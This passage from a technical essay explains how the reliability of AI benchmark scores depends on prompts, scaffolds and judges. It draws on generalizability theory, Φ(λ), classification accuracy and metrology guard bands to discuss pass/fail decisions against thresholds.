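The retest of CIFAR-10 by Recht and colleagues is a real example. The models lost about 3 to 15 points on the new images, and the best models lost the least. Recht and colleagues got a closer fit on the probit scale, which is similar to log-odds but uses the bell curve. On this scale, 50 percent corresponds to 0, 84 percent to 1 and 98 percent to about 2. These are the losses of four of the models on the three scales, calculated from the published accuracies.

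| Model | Original set | New set | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds | Loss on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet (best model) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Random features (weakest model) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

The weakest model lost more than four times as many percentage points as the best one. The best model lost somewhat more in log-odds, and the four losses are nearly identical on the probit scale. The greater robustness to the new images that the paper attributes to the better models almost disappears on that scale.

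Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how this could arise, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Each AI model has a skill s, and each image has a difficulty. The chance of a correct answer rises with the skill minus the difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean d and variance v, an AI model's accuracy on the probit scale is

(s − d) / √(v + 1)

A harder test set has a higher d, which lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount on this scale. A different v widens or narrows all the gaps between models but doesn't change their order.

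The choice between percentage points and log-odds matters when testers use a shift measured on one model to correct another model's score. In the example with models A and B, the less helpful prompt lowers A's score by 23 points. Testers who subtract 23 points from B's 90 percent would expect B to score 67 under that prompt and fail a pass mark of 70. Subtracting 1 from B's log-odds gives the correct score of 77, which passes.

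## Agent benchmarks, where the scaffold may be error or part of the system

Agent benchmarks set tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program or rebooking a flight. The scaffold, which many developers call a harness, gives the model its tools and determines how much of its earlier work it sees, what happens after a mistake and when it stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro under a standardized scaffold and 55.4 percent under Claude Code, the scaffold made by the model's developer. If the pass mark were 50 percent, the model would pass only under Claude Code.

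Whether this 9.5-point gap is error depends on what is being measured. A company that wants to buy Claude Code with this model needs to know how well the two work together, so the scaffold's contribution is part of what it is paying for. A company that plans to put the model into its own software needs to know how good the model is under scaffolds in general, so the effect of any particular scaffold is error.

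### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The best data on this question come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models on nine agent benchmarks with common software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the first 21,730 attempts at tasks, which cost about $40,000. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies generalizability theory to a later version of the data, with 29,923 attempts, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. It counts one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models, and calls a model with its scaffold a system.

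The data have large gaps. Only nine of the 54 models appear on every benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on just one. Each benchmark has two or three scaffolds, usually a general-purpose one and one or two built for that kind of task. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 real bug reports, the data cover 24 models and two scaffolds but only 26 of the 48 possible combinations, so at most two models ran under both scaffolds.

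The usual method of estimating variance components from mean squares needs a complete table of scores, so Hardy and colleagues used a Bayesian model instead. For each benchmark, they treat the log-odds that model m solves item i under scaffold a as a sum of effects:

log-odds = μ + ν(m) + ν(i) + ν(a) + ν(mi) + ν(ia) + ν(ma)

Whether an attempt then succeeds depends partly on chance, which has a fixed variance of π²/3 (about 3.3) on this scale. Few combinations of model, item and scaffold have more than one attempt, so the three-way interaction cannot be separated from this residual.

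A Bayesian analysis starts with a broad range of plausible values for each variance component and uses the data to narrow it. The resulting posterior distribution gives the probability of each possible value. If the data contain little information about a component, its distribution stays wide, whereas ordinary methods may estimate the component as exactly zero. Hardy and colleagues calculated the coefficients for each of thousands of draws from this distribution, so their results reflect the uncertainty about the variance components.

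With nᵢ items and nₐ scaffolds, the coefficient for ranking models is

Eρ²(model) = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mi)/nᵢ + σ²(ma)/nₐ + σ²(mia)/(nᵢnₐ)]

For ranking systems, it is

Eρ²(system) = S / [S + (σ²(mi) + σ²(ia) + σ²(mia))/nᵢ], where S = σ²(m) + σ²(a) + σ²(ma)

The interaction between model and scaffold, σ²(ma), is error in the first formula and part of the universe-score variance in the second. The scaffold's main effect, σ²(a), appears only in the second formula, also as part of the universe-score variance, because a better scaffold makes a better system.

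These are the median estimates for the nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Combinations tested | Eρ², models | Eρ², systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Using websites | 23 of 26 | 0.148 | 0.974 |
| AssistantBench | Finding information on the web | 30 of 36 | 0.182 | 0.935 |
| GAIA | Questions that need several tools | 34 of 42 | 0.318 | 0.990 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 14 of 26 | 0.375 | 0.994 |
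| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing bugs | 26 of 48 | 0.543 | 0.993 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 42 of 69 | 0.572 | 0.944 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | 25 of 38 | 0.628 | 0.987 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 37 of 51 | 0.811 | 0.975 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 56 of 102 | 0.841 | 0.972 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems (a model with its scaffold) very reliably, but only two reach the conventional reliability coefficient of 0.8 for ranking models. A reader can trust the order of entries on the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard but learns almost nothing from it about which model would be best under another scaffold. More tasks would hardly help, for the same reason that more questions can't make up for having a single judge. Even unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most 0.10 on any of the benchmarks.

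The τ-bench and SciCode rows need particular caution. Kapoor and colleagues excluded one τ-bench scaffold from their analysis because its worked examples had leaked test data, but Hardy and colleagues still list it among their scaffolds. On SciCode, every model solved less than 10 percent of the tasks, and small differences near zero look larger in log-odds than in percentage points. The variance shares that Hardy and colleagues estimated directly on the 0-or-1 scores imply an Eρ² of only about 0.4 for SciCode.

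Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the models, given the same tasks. This inter-scaffold reliability ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The 95 percent interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so its scaffolds may agree moderately or hardly at all.

A scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without much changing the total. Hardy and colleagues analyzed all nine benchmarks together and estimated an 84 percent probability that the interaction between scaffolds and tasks is larger than the interaction between models and tasks.

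The same joint analysis shows why a ranking over several benchmarks is more reliable. On the log-odds scale, the variance between models is about 0.61. The interaction of models with benchmarks adds about 0.27, with scaffolds 0.13, and with benchmark-scaffold pairs 0.30. With one benchmark and one scaffold, these three interactions give an error variance of 0.70, so Eρ² cannot exceed 0.61/1.31, or about 0.46. Using nine benchmarks divides the benchmark and benchmark-scaffold terms by nine, which reduces the error variance to 0.19 and raises the limit to about 0.76. For an equal total number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with nine. They estimate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give an Eρ² of about 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set costs more than $47,000.

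Their adjusted model scores also agreed better with four other agent benchmarks than plain averages did, with a mean Kendall's τ of 0.79 compared with 0.46. But each comparison covers only 6 to 20 models, and all the intervals for the improvement include zero.

### One benchmark, three claims

To estimate absolute reliability, Hardy and colleagues switched from log-odds to the scale of the scores themselves, because thresholds are normally set in percentages. Φ was lower than Eρ² on all nine benchmarks, and on several it stayed near zero no matter how many tasks they assumed.

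SWE-bench Verified Mini shows where the difference comes from. An ordinary linear model in their appendix divides the variance of a single attempt on this benchmark as follows:

| Component | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Item | 0.153 |
| Scaffold | 0.246 |
| Model | 0.056 |
| Item × scaffold | 0.068 |
| Item × model | 0.089 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.057 |
| Residual | 0.331 |

The calculation that follows is not in the paper, but it applies the paper's formulas to these shares. With 50 tasks, one scaffold and the model as the object of measurement, the error variances are

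σ²(δ) = 0.089/50 + 0.057 + 0.331/50 = 0.065

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + 0.153/50 + 0.246 + 0.068/50 = 0.316

Eρ² is therefore 0.056/(0.056 + 0.065), or about 0.46, and Φ is 0.056/(0.056 + 0.316), or about 0.15. The scaffold's main effect makes up more than three quarters of the absolute error.

If the system is the object of measurement, the universe-score variance is 0.056 + 0.246 + 0.057 = 0.359, and only the choice of tasks and the residual remain as error. A third possible claim is about models under one named scaffold. The scaffold is then a fixed facet, and its interaction with the model counts as signal.

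| What the score describes | Universe-score variance | σ²(δ) | σ²(Δ) | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, under scaffolds in general | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.316 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| The model, under one named scaffold | 0.113 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| The system of model and scaffold | 0.359 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Every row uses the same scores, and the first and last rows also have the same denominator of Φ, 0.372. Changing the object from the model to the system moves 0.303 of this variance (the scaffold's main effect and its interaction with the model) from error to universe score, but it also narrows the claim. A system's score of 70 percent measures how that model performs with that scaffold on tasks of this kind. It gives no assurance that the model would score close to 70 percent with a different scaffold.

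Most of the variance between systems, 0.246 out of 0.359, comes from the scaffolds. A ranking of systems can therefore have a coefficient of 0.97 largely because some scaffolds are better than others. The middle row is more relevant to someone who has already chosen a scaffold.

If about a third of all attempts succeed, the total variance of a single attempt is about 0.22. The standard error of a score is then about 5 percentage points as a measure of the system and about 26 points as a measure of the model, which is too large for any ordinary pass mark to be usable.

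Measuring the model requires testing it under more scaffolds. With these shares, unlimited tasks under one scaffold would raise Eρ² only to 0.50 and Φ to 0.16. Ten scaffolds with the original 50 tasks would raise them to 0.87 and 0.61. Without extra attempts, five tasks under each of ten scaffolds would still do better than 50 tasks under one, with an Eρ² of 0.65 and a Φ of 0.39. This comparison leaves out the work of setting up ten scaffolds, which may be greater than the work of running the attempts.

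### Why two scaffolds are too few

The exact values in this example are unreliable, because two scaffolds provide very little information about how much scaffolds vary in general. If scaffold effects are normally distributed and there is no other error, a 95 percent interval for a variance estimated from two scaffolds runs from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it.

Hardy and colleagues' Bayesian version of the linear model puts the scaffold's share of the variance at 0.645 instead of 0.246. The share is higher because data from two scaffolds can't rule out a very large scaffold variance, and the published figure is an average over the posterior distribution, which includes those large values. With the Bayesian shares, Eρ² for models falls slightly, to 0.40, but Φ falls to 0.04. Both coefficients for systems rise to 0.99. The contrast between models and systems is therefore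 much better established than any particular value of Φ.

Hardy and colleagues advise against absolute scoring on these data because there is "simply not enough signal relative to noise". They note that the scaffolds are not a random sample. Developers often build a scaffold and a benchmark together, and comparing a specialist scaffold with a generalist one may exaggerate the differences among the scaffolds that a sensible user would consider.

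Scaffolds do have large effects on this benchmark, though. HAL's own leaderboard page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, lists 15 of its 18 models under two scaffolds, a larger overlap than in the data set that Hardy and colleagues analyzed. A model's two scores differ by 28 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with high reasoning effort scored 72 percent with one scaffold and 40 percent with the other, and o4-mini with high effort scored 50 and 2 percent. Most of these scores come from a single run of 50 tasks, but chance can hardly explain gaps this large.

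### Testing every model under every scaffold

A complete design avoids the problem of missing combinations. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models under the same four scaffolds on three benchmarks. These are the percentages of tasks solved on one of them, a set of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Average |
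|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 40.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 | 39.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| All models | 32.4 | 31.4 | 27.9 | 34.6 | 31.6 |

Claude leads GPT by 8 points under OpenHands and trails it by 30 under PI. This 38-point change is about three times its standard error, even treating the four scores as independent, but it is also the most extreme of several possible comparisons.

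The cause seems to lie partly in how the scaffolds handle mistakes. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can block the whole attempt. GPT set explicit limits on most of its commands and did well under PI. OpenHands stops an attempt after repeated identical errors. This rule ended 55 attempts across the benchmarks, 48 of them because Kimi kept issuing the same incomplete command. Kimi scored highest on all three benchmarks under openJiuwen.

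The variance component for the scaffold's main effect, calculated from the table, is slightly negative and is treated as zero. The interaction component is about 56 squared points, a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and includes run-to-run noise because only one run of each task counts. With one scaffold, Eρ² is about 0.86 for all five models, because their abilities differ widely, but only about 0.39 for the three strongest. Three models are too few for a reliable value, but most buyers choose among models like these.

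Scaffolds had much smaller effects on *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organize scattered information. Their average effects ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. Seven of the nine models changed by at most 2.3 points between scaffolds, so the interaction between model and scaffold was also small. Three identical runs of one system differed by up to 0.4 points.

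*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares systems across many benchmarks and concludes that the choice of model matters far more than the choice of scaffold, because the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects. But its statistical model has no term for the interaction between model and scaffold. The same measure would favor models even more on Terminal-Bench 4, where model averages span 47 points and scaffold averages span only 7, yet the top two models swap ranks when the scaffold changes. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific tasks under both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither scaffold was consistently better and that the effect depended on the model.

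*MedicalHarness* (2026) repeats each combination of model and scaffold, so it can separate their interaction from run-to-run noise. But its summary figure, the "harness share", adds the scaffold's main effect to the interaction. Readers need the two separately to tell whether the scaffold could change a ranking.

### A change of one setting

Changing the scaffold can also have a large effect without installing new software. The official program for τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, comes with four scaffolds, and the user selects one with a single setting. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models under all four scaffolds on the same 15 retail tasks. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

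| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score fell by 0.267 when only the scaffold changed, from tool-calling to ReAct. ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models, so much of the effect is a shift they share. With a pass mark of 0.5, every model would pass under the other three scaffolds, but only Sonnet would pass under ReAct. Model and scaffold also interact somewhat, since GPT-4o ties with Sonnet under the act scaffold but comes last under ReAct.

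The study is too small to establish these effects firmly. A fall of 0.267 is a difference of four tasks, and none of the comparisons between a model's best and worst scaffold was statistically significant. When Zhang and colleagues reran Sonnet with tool-calling, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. They therefore present the results as estimates. The scaffold's main effect explained 2.9 percent of the variance and the model's explained 0.8 percent, while the tasks accounted for most of the rest.

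### When a score says something about the model

A scaffold can do so much of a task that changing the model doesn't change the score. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, ComtradeBench, requires an agent to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Its standard scaffold automatically repeated failed requests, removed duplicate records and submitted the result. On one task, seven models from three providers produced exactly the same submissions in every run, all of them correct. When the models had to do these steps themselves, four still got everything right, one averaged 0.4 and two scored zero. With the standard scaffold, σ²(m) is zero, so adding more tasks could not produce a ranking of the models, although the score was still a good description of the system.

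Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score supports a claim about a model's capability only if the model itself makes the decisions the benchmark is meant to test. If it doesn't, the testers can either let the model make those decisions or report the score as the whole system's.

Developers often test their models in their own scaffolds, so the natural thing to evaluate is the whole system of model and scaffold. On the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks, Li and colleagues found that GPT solved 55.6 percent in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, and Claude solved 49.2 percent in Claude Code. This is a fair comparison of two products. But both models scored higher in other scaffolds, with GPT reaching 60.3 percent in PI and Claude 57.1 percent in OpenHands. Those higher scores are irrelevant to a buyer who will use the product as sold. A buyer who can choose any scaffold should compare the best combinations of model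 and scaffold. So should an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could be dangerous if someone built a better scaffold for it.

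## The statistics of judging one model against a fixed score

The dependability index Φ does not depend on the pass mark. But if every model scores above 50 percent, a rough benchmark is enough to show that they all pass a mark of 20 percent, while deciding which ones pass a mark of 60 percent may require a much more precise benchmark. In 1977 Robert Brennan and Michael Kane therefore introduced Φ(λ), a version of the index that includes the pass mark, or cut score, λ.

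### Adding the cut score to the index

Brennan derives Φ(λ) from the agreement between two tests. Suppose model m takes tests I and J, which draw separate random conditions from the same universe. Its distance from the cut score on test I is

X(mI) − λ = (μ − λ) + ν(m) + Δ(mI)

Here μ − λ is the distance of the average model from the cut score, ν(m) is the model effect and Δ(mI) is the absolute error. On test J only the error is different. The product of the two distances measures agreement, since it is positive if the model lands on the same side of the line both times and negative if it doesn't. In the average over all models and pairs of tests, the products of uncorrelated terms disappear, which leaves

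A = σ²(m) + (μ − λ)²

Agreement would be at its maximum if both tests gave identical scores. The error would then be multiplied by itself, which adds its variance:

A(max) = σ²(m) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)

Φ(λ) is the first quantity as a proportion of the second:

Φ(λ) = [σ²(m) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(m) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]

Φ(λ) takes its lowest possible value, Φ, when the average model is exactly at the cut score. Estimating Φ(λ) from data requires a small correction. Error in the average score makes the estimate of the squared distance (μ − λ)² too large on average, so Brennan subtracts the variance of that error.

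The index has a serious weakness for decisions about a single model, because it rises as the average model moves away from the cut score, even if the test is no more precise. Suppose σ²(m) is 0.01, so that universe scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and σ²(Δ) is 0.002, which gives a standard error of about 4.5 points. Φ(λ) is 0.010/0.012, or 0.83, when the average model is at the cut score, and 0.050/0.052, or 0.96, when it is 20 points away.

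The higher value does reflect fewer wrong verdicts overall. If scores follow a bell curve, the test puts about 13 percent of models on the wrong side of the line when the average model is at the line, but only about 2 percent when the average is 20 points away, because few models are then close to the line. But a model whose universe score is 3 points above the line fails 25 percent of the time in both cases, and a model exactly at the line fails half the time. As with the other coefficients, adding very weak models to the study would also raise Φ(λ).

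### The error-tolerance ratio

In 1996 Kane proposed comparing the size of the error with the error that a particular use can bear, which he called the tolerance. In a passage that Brennan quotes, he points out that an error of one ounce is unnecessarily small for a bathroom scale and far too large for a laboratory scale that weighs tissue samples. Kane's error-tolerance ratio, E/T, is the root mean square of the errors divided by the root mean square of the tolerances. For a cut score, the natural tolerance is the distance between a model's universe score and the line, so that

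E/T(λ) = σ(Δ) / √[σ²(m) + (μ − λ)²]

Φ(λ) = 1 / [1 + E/T(λ)²]

In the example, the ratio is 0.45 when the average model scores at the threshold and 0.20 when it scores 20 points away. A ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.8.

In this form the ratio contains the same information as Φ(λ) and has the same weakness. Its advantage is that users can choose another tolerance. For example, Brennan suggests a tolerance of one point when essay graders discuss any marks more than one point apart until they are closer. For a decision about one model, the tolerance can be that model's distance from the line. With a standard error of 4.5 points, the ratio is then 0.22 for a model 20 points from the line and 1.5 for a model 3 points from it.

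### How many blood-pressure readings a cut score requires

Brennan applies the ratio to a 1988 study by Llabre and colleagues, in which 40 people wore a portable monitor that took each person's blood pressure three times in a laboratory, three times at home and three times at work. The people are the objects of measurement and the readings are the facet. Brennan sets the cut scores at 120 for systolic pressure (when the heart beats) and 80 for diastolic pressure (between beats), both in millimetres of mercury. The last two columns, calculated from the study's variance components, show how many readings are needed to raise Φ to 0.8 and how many to lower the error-tolerance ratio to 0.5.

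| Place and type of reading | Average | Cut score | Standard error of one reading | Readings for Φ of 0.8 | Readings for E/T(λ) of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, systolic | 124 | 120 | 4.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Laboratory, diastolic | 79 | 80 | 3.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Home, systolic | 122 | 120 | 15.3 | 7 | 7 |
| Home, diastolic | 74 | 80 | 10.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Work, systolic | 115 | 120 | 12.9 | 5 | 4 |
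| Work, diastolic | 76 | 80 | 9.1 | 6 | 5 |

One blood pressure reading is enough in the laboratory, where pressure varies little between readings, but pressure varies much more at home. For diastolic pressure at home, taking the cut score into account reduces the number of readings needed from ten to six, because the average person is 6 mm below the cut score and most people are therefore easy to classify.

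However, six readings don't help much if a person's universe score is 79. The standard error of the six-reading average is 4.3 mm, so the average would come out above 80 about 41 percent of the time. To keep the risk of a wrong verdict at 5 percent, a doctor would need 4 home readings for someone 10 mm from the threshold, 13 for someone 5 mm from it and 77 for someone 2 mm from it, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance. The monitor also took all the readings in one place on the same day, so taking more of them would not average out whatever raised or lowered a person's pressure that day.

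### Why Φ(λ) is not the probability of a correct decision

Readers can easily mistake a Φ(λ) of 0.8 to mean that 80 percent of the verdicts are right, because the index lies between 0 and 1 and refers to a pass mark. *A Robust Indicator Mean-Based Method for Estimating Generalizability Theory Absolute Error* (2024) comes close to this reading when it describes the index as reflecting "dependability or random classification agreement" at the cut score.

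The index Φ(λ) compares squared distances, so it can differ from the share of verdicts that are correct. Suppose every model's universe score is 10 points above the threshold and the standard error is also 10 points. The squared distance and the error variance are both 100, so Φ(λ) is 0.50. A model fails only if error lowers its score by more than 10 points, which happens 16 percent of the time if errors are normally distributed, so 84 percent of the verdicts are correct.

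The index can also be higher than the probability of a correct classification. Suppose half of the models are 1 point above the line, the other half are 40 points above it, and the standard error is 3 points. The distant models are almost always classified correctly and the close ones 63 percent of the time, so the overall rate is 82 percent. Yet Φ(λ) is 0.99, because the index uses squared distances, and a model 40 points away contributes 1,600 times as much as a model 1 point away.

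The method Brennan uses to derive Φ(λ) can also produce a probability, the proportion of consistent verdicts, if one instead scores agreement as 1 when two tests lead to the same verdict and 0 when they don't. Correcting that proportion for chance agreement gives Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026; not the Zhu of *CyclicJudge*) measured how far Φ(λ) can be from the proportion of correct verdicts. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and Zhu chose which claims each answer would contain, so the correct score was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which claims were present. In 180 cases it gave ten usable verdicts, and 4.7 percent of these verdicts were wrong. Nearly all the errors were lenient. The judge accepted 10.4 percent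 of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1 percent of those present.

In this study, the answers are the objects of measurement and the claims are the items. The table compares the judge with an error-free scorer (the correct verdicts). "L-L" is Livingston-Lewis accuracy, a third statistic.

| Pass mark (claims out of 10) | Judge's pass-fail accuracy | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), error-free | L-L, judge | L-L, error-free |
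|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

The judge made the correct pass/fail decision on 90 to 96 percent of the answers, but Φ(λ) was between 0.52 and 0.74. Even for the error-free scorer, it was 0.54 to 0.68. One reason is that Φ(λ) treats the ten claims as a random sample from a larger set. An answer that contains six of these ten claims might contain only four of another ten, and Φ(λ) counts that difference as error even if the scorer makes no mistakes.

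With pass marks of 4 and 5, Φ(λ) is higher for the judge than for the error-free scorer because the judge's leniency raised the average score by about half a claim. This moved the average further from these pass marks and increased (μ − λ)², so the judge's systematic error made the test look more dependable.

### What Livingston-Lewis accuracy estimates

Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, presented a method that estimates a probability from only one test. It distinguishes between classification consistency and classification accuracy. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define consistency as the likelihood of getting the same verdict if the test is given again, and accuracy as whether the verdict matches the category of the true score.

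The method first uses the reliability of the scores to work out how many right-or-wrong items the test is equivalent to. (Zhu used the ten claims.) It then estimates how the true scores are distributed, calculates the chance of a correct verdict at each true score and averages these chances. For example, an answer that contains 60 percent of all relevant claims should pass a mark of five out of ten. With ten randomly chosen claims, it has an 83 percent chance of containing at least five, so 0.83 goes into the average for accuracy. Two separate checklists would give the same verdict 72 percent of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). Consistency is lower than accuracy because either verdict can be wrong.

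The error-free scorer's accuracy of 0.75 to 0.85 therefore measures how often a verdict from these ten claims would match the verdict from all relevant claims. That matters to a school that writes a new checklist every year, but a company that always uses the same checklist and worries about the judge's mistakes should compare the judge's verdicts with the correct verdicts for that checklist.

Livingston-Lewis accuracy also does not measure whether the judge is too lenient, because it treats the average score that this judge would give as the true score. In a simulation by Zhu that involved no sampling of claims, the judge's true scores differed from the correct ones, and verdicts matched the judge's true scores 3 to 8 percentage points more often than they matched the correct scores.

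Zhu's figures describe one judge and artificial answers to effectively 13 of the 15 questions, because the judge's output was unusable for every answer to the other two. Counting all 30 unusable outputs as wrong verdicts would lower the accuracy at a pass mark of five from 0.93 to 0.80. However, the gap between Φ(λ) and the accuracy of an error-free scorer does not depend on the judge.

### The chance of misjudging a single model

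To decide about a single model, testers need to know the chance of an error for that model. Suppose a high benchmark score indicates a dangerous capability, the threshold is 0.60, and a model's universe score is 0.64. If the model scores below 0.60 on the test, the testers will wrongly conclude that it is below the threshold, which is a false clearance.

If the choice of questions is the only source of error and its standard error is 0.02, as with about 580 right-or-wrong questions, the line is two standard errors below the universe score. Under a bell curve, the model scores below the line 2 percent of the time. But suppose the testers used only one prompt, and the choice of prompt shifts scores with a standard deviation of 0.04. The variances add up, so the total standard error is

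σ(Δ) = √(0.02² + 0.04²) = 0.045

The threshold is now 0.04/0.045 = 0.89 standard errors away, so the chance of false clearance is 19 percent. Because this is absolute error, the 0.04 for prompt variation has to include both the prompt's main effect and its interaction with the model.

The 19 percent is an average over all the prompts the testers might have chosen. With a prompt that lowers the score by 0.06, the figure would be 84 percent.

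In practice, testers don't know the universe score and have to start from the line. Of all the models that are at or above the line, one exactly on it is the most likely to be cleared. To hold that chance at 5 percent, the observed score has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below the line:

0.60 − 1.645 × 0.045 = 0.53

If the testers had counted only the error from the questions, they would have set this limit at 0.57. The table shows how often models would be cleared when the total standard error is 0.045.

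| Universe score | Cleared if the score is below 0.60 | Cleared if the score is below 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 19% | 0.6% |
| 0.60 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.55 | 87% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 99% | 72% |
| 0.45 | over 99.9% | 96% |

Under the stricter limit, the testers would clear a model with a universe score of 0.55 only 30 percent of the time, even though it is below the line. A more precise test would let them clear such models more often. Asking an unlimited number of questions under the same prompt would raise the limit only from 0.526 to 0.534, but dividing the original questions among four randomly chosen prompts would raise it to 0.553. The testers would then clear a model at 0.50 in 97 percent of cases instead of 72.

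When a model is tested against a threshold, the standard error should be the one for scores at that threshold. Lee and Harris call this a conditional standard error, because it depends on the true score, and think researchers have given it too little attention compared with reliability coefficients. With 500 right-or-wrong questions, the standard error from the questions is 2.2 points for a model at 60 percent but only 1.0 point for a model at 95 percent. A standard error averaged over many models can therefore be far off for a threshold near either end of the scale.

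### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. This is reasonable for the error from the choice of questions, because the score is an average over hundreds of them. But if the testers use one prompt, its effect is a single draw from a distribution whose shape they may not know. Suppose nine out of ten prompts raise the score by 0.013 and the tenth lowers it by 0.12, perhaps because models misunderstand the answer format. The average shift is still zero and the standard deviation is still 0.04. For a model with a universe score of 0.70, a bell curve would give a 1 percent chance of scoring below 0.60. The actual chance is about 8 percent, nearly all of it due to the bad prompt.

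The testers also need to know the standard deviation of the shift, but they can't estimate it from one condition, because the usual variance formula divides by the number of conditions minus one, which is zero. Lee and Harris give a similar example from education. If candidates take a test only once, coefficient alpha leaves out differences between testing occasions and probably makes the test look more reliable than it is.

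Repeated runs don't supply the missing information either. In an early trial, Zhu had a judge grade 20 answers twice, and the scores were identical. Zhu therefore proposes giving the judge several wordings of the instructions, and simulated studies with three wordings and 210 answers. The estimates of the variance due to wording were right on average, but their standard deviation was as large as the variance itself. Φ averaged 0.87 but ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 in the middle 90 percent of the simulated studies.

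Testers with only one condition can use a standard deviation from studies of similar benchmarks if they assume that the prompts or judges in those studies varied about as much as the acceptable ones for their own test. Otherwise they can limit their claim to the prompt they used.

### Guard bands in metrology

Engineers and regulators faced the same problem with instruments, food samples and waste water long before AI benchmarks existed. The standard reference is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide that a joint committee of international measurement organizations wrote and published as JCGM 106. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) also published it.

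The guide distinguishes between the tolerance limit, which the true value must not cross, and the acceptance limit, with which the inspector compares the measured value. The gap between them is the guard band. In the AI example, the tolerance limit is 0.60, the acceptance limit is 0.53 and the guard band is 0.07. Without a guard band, a measurement right at the limit has a 50 percent risk of a wrong verdict. The guide calls deciding without a guard band "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", since the producer and the consumer both bear the consequences of errors. Inspectors who do this usually require a minimum precision. One rule for checking measuring instruments limits twice the standard uncertainty to a third of the largest error the instrument is allowed, which is much like setting a maximum for Kane's error-tolerance ratio.

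A common guard band is two standard errors wide, which limits the risk of accepting a bad item to 2.3 percent. In the AI example, it would lower the acceptance limit to 0.51.

A guard band can also be on the other side of the limit. In the guide's example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 percent on a road with a speed limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only if the measured speed is at least about 107 km/h. This guard band protects the driver, while the one around 0.60 protects the public. The statistics do not determine whom to protect or how much risk to accept, and the guide calls the choice of limits a business or policy decision.

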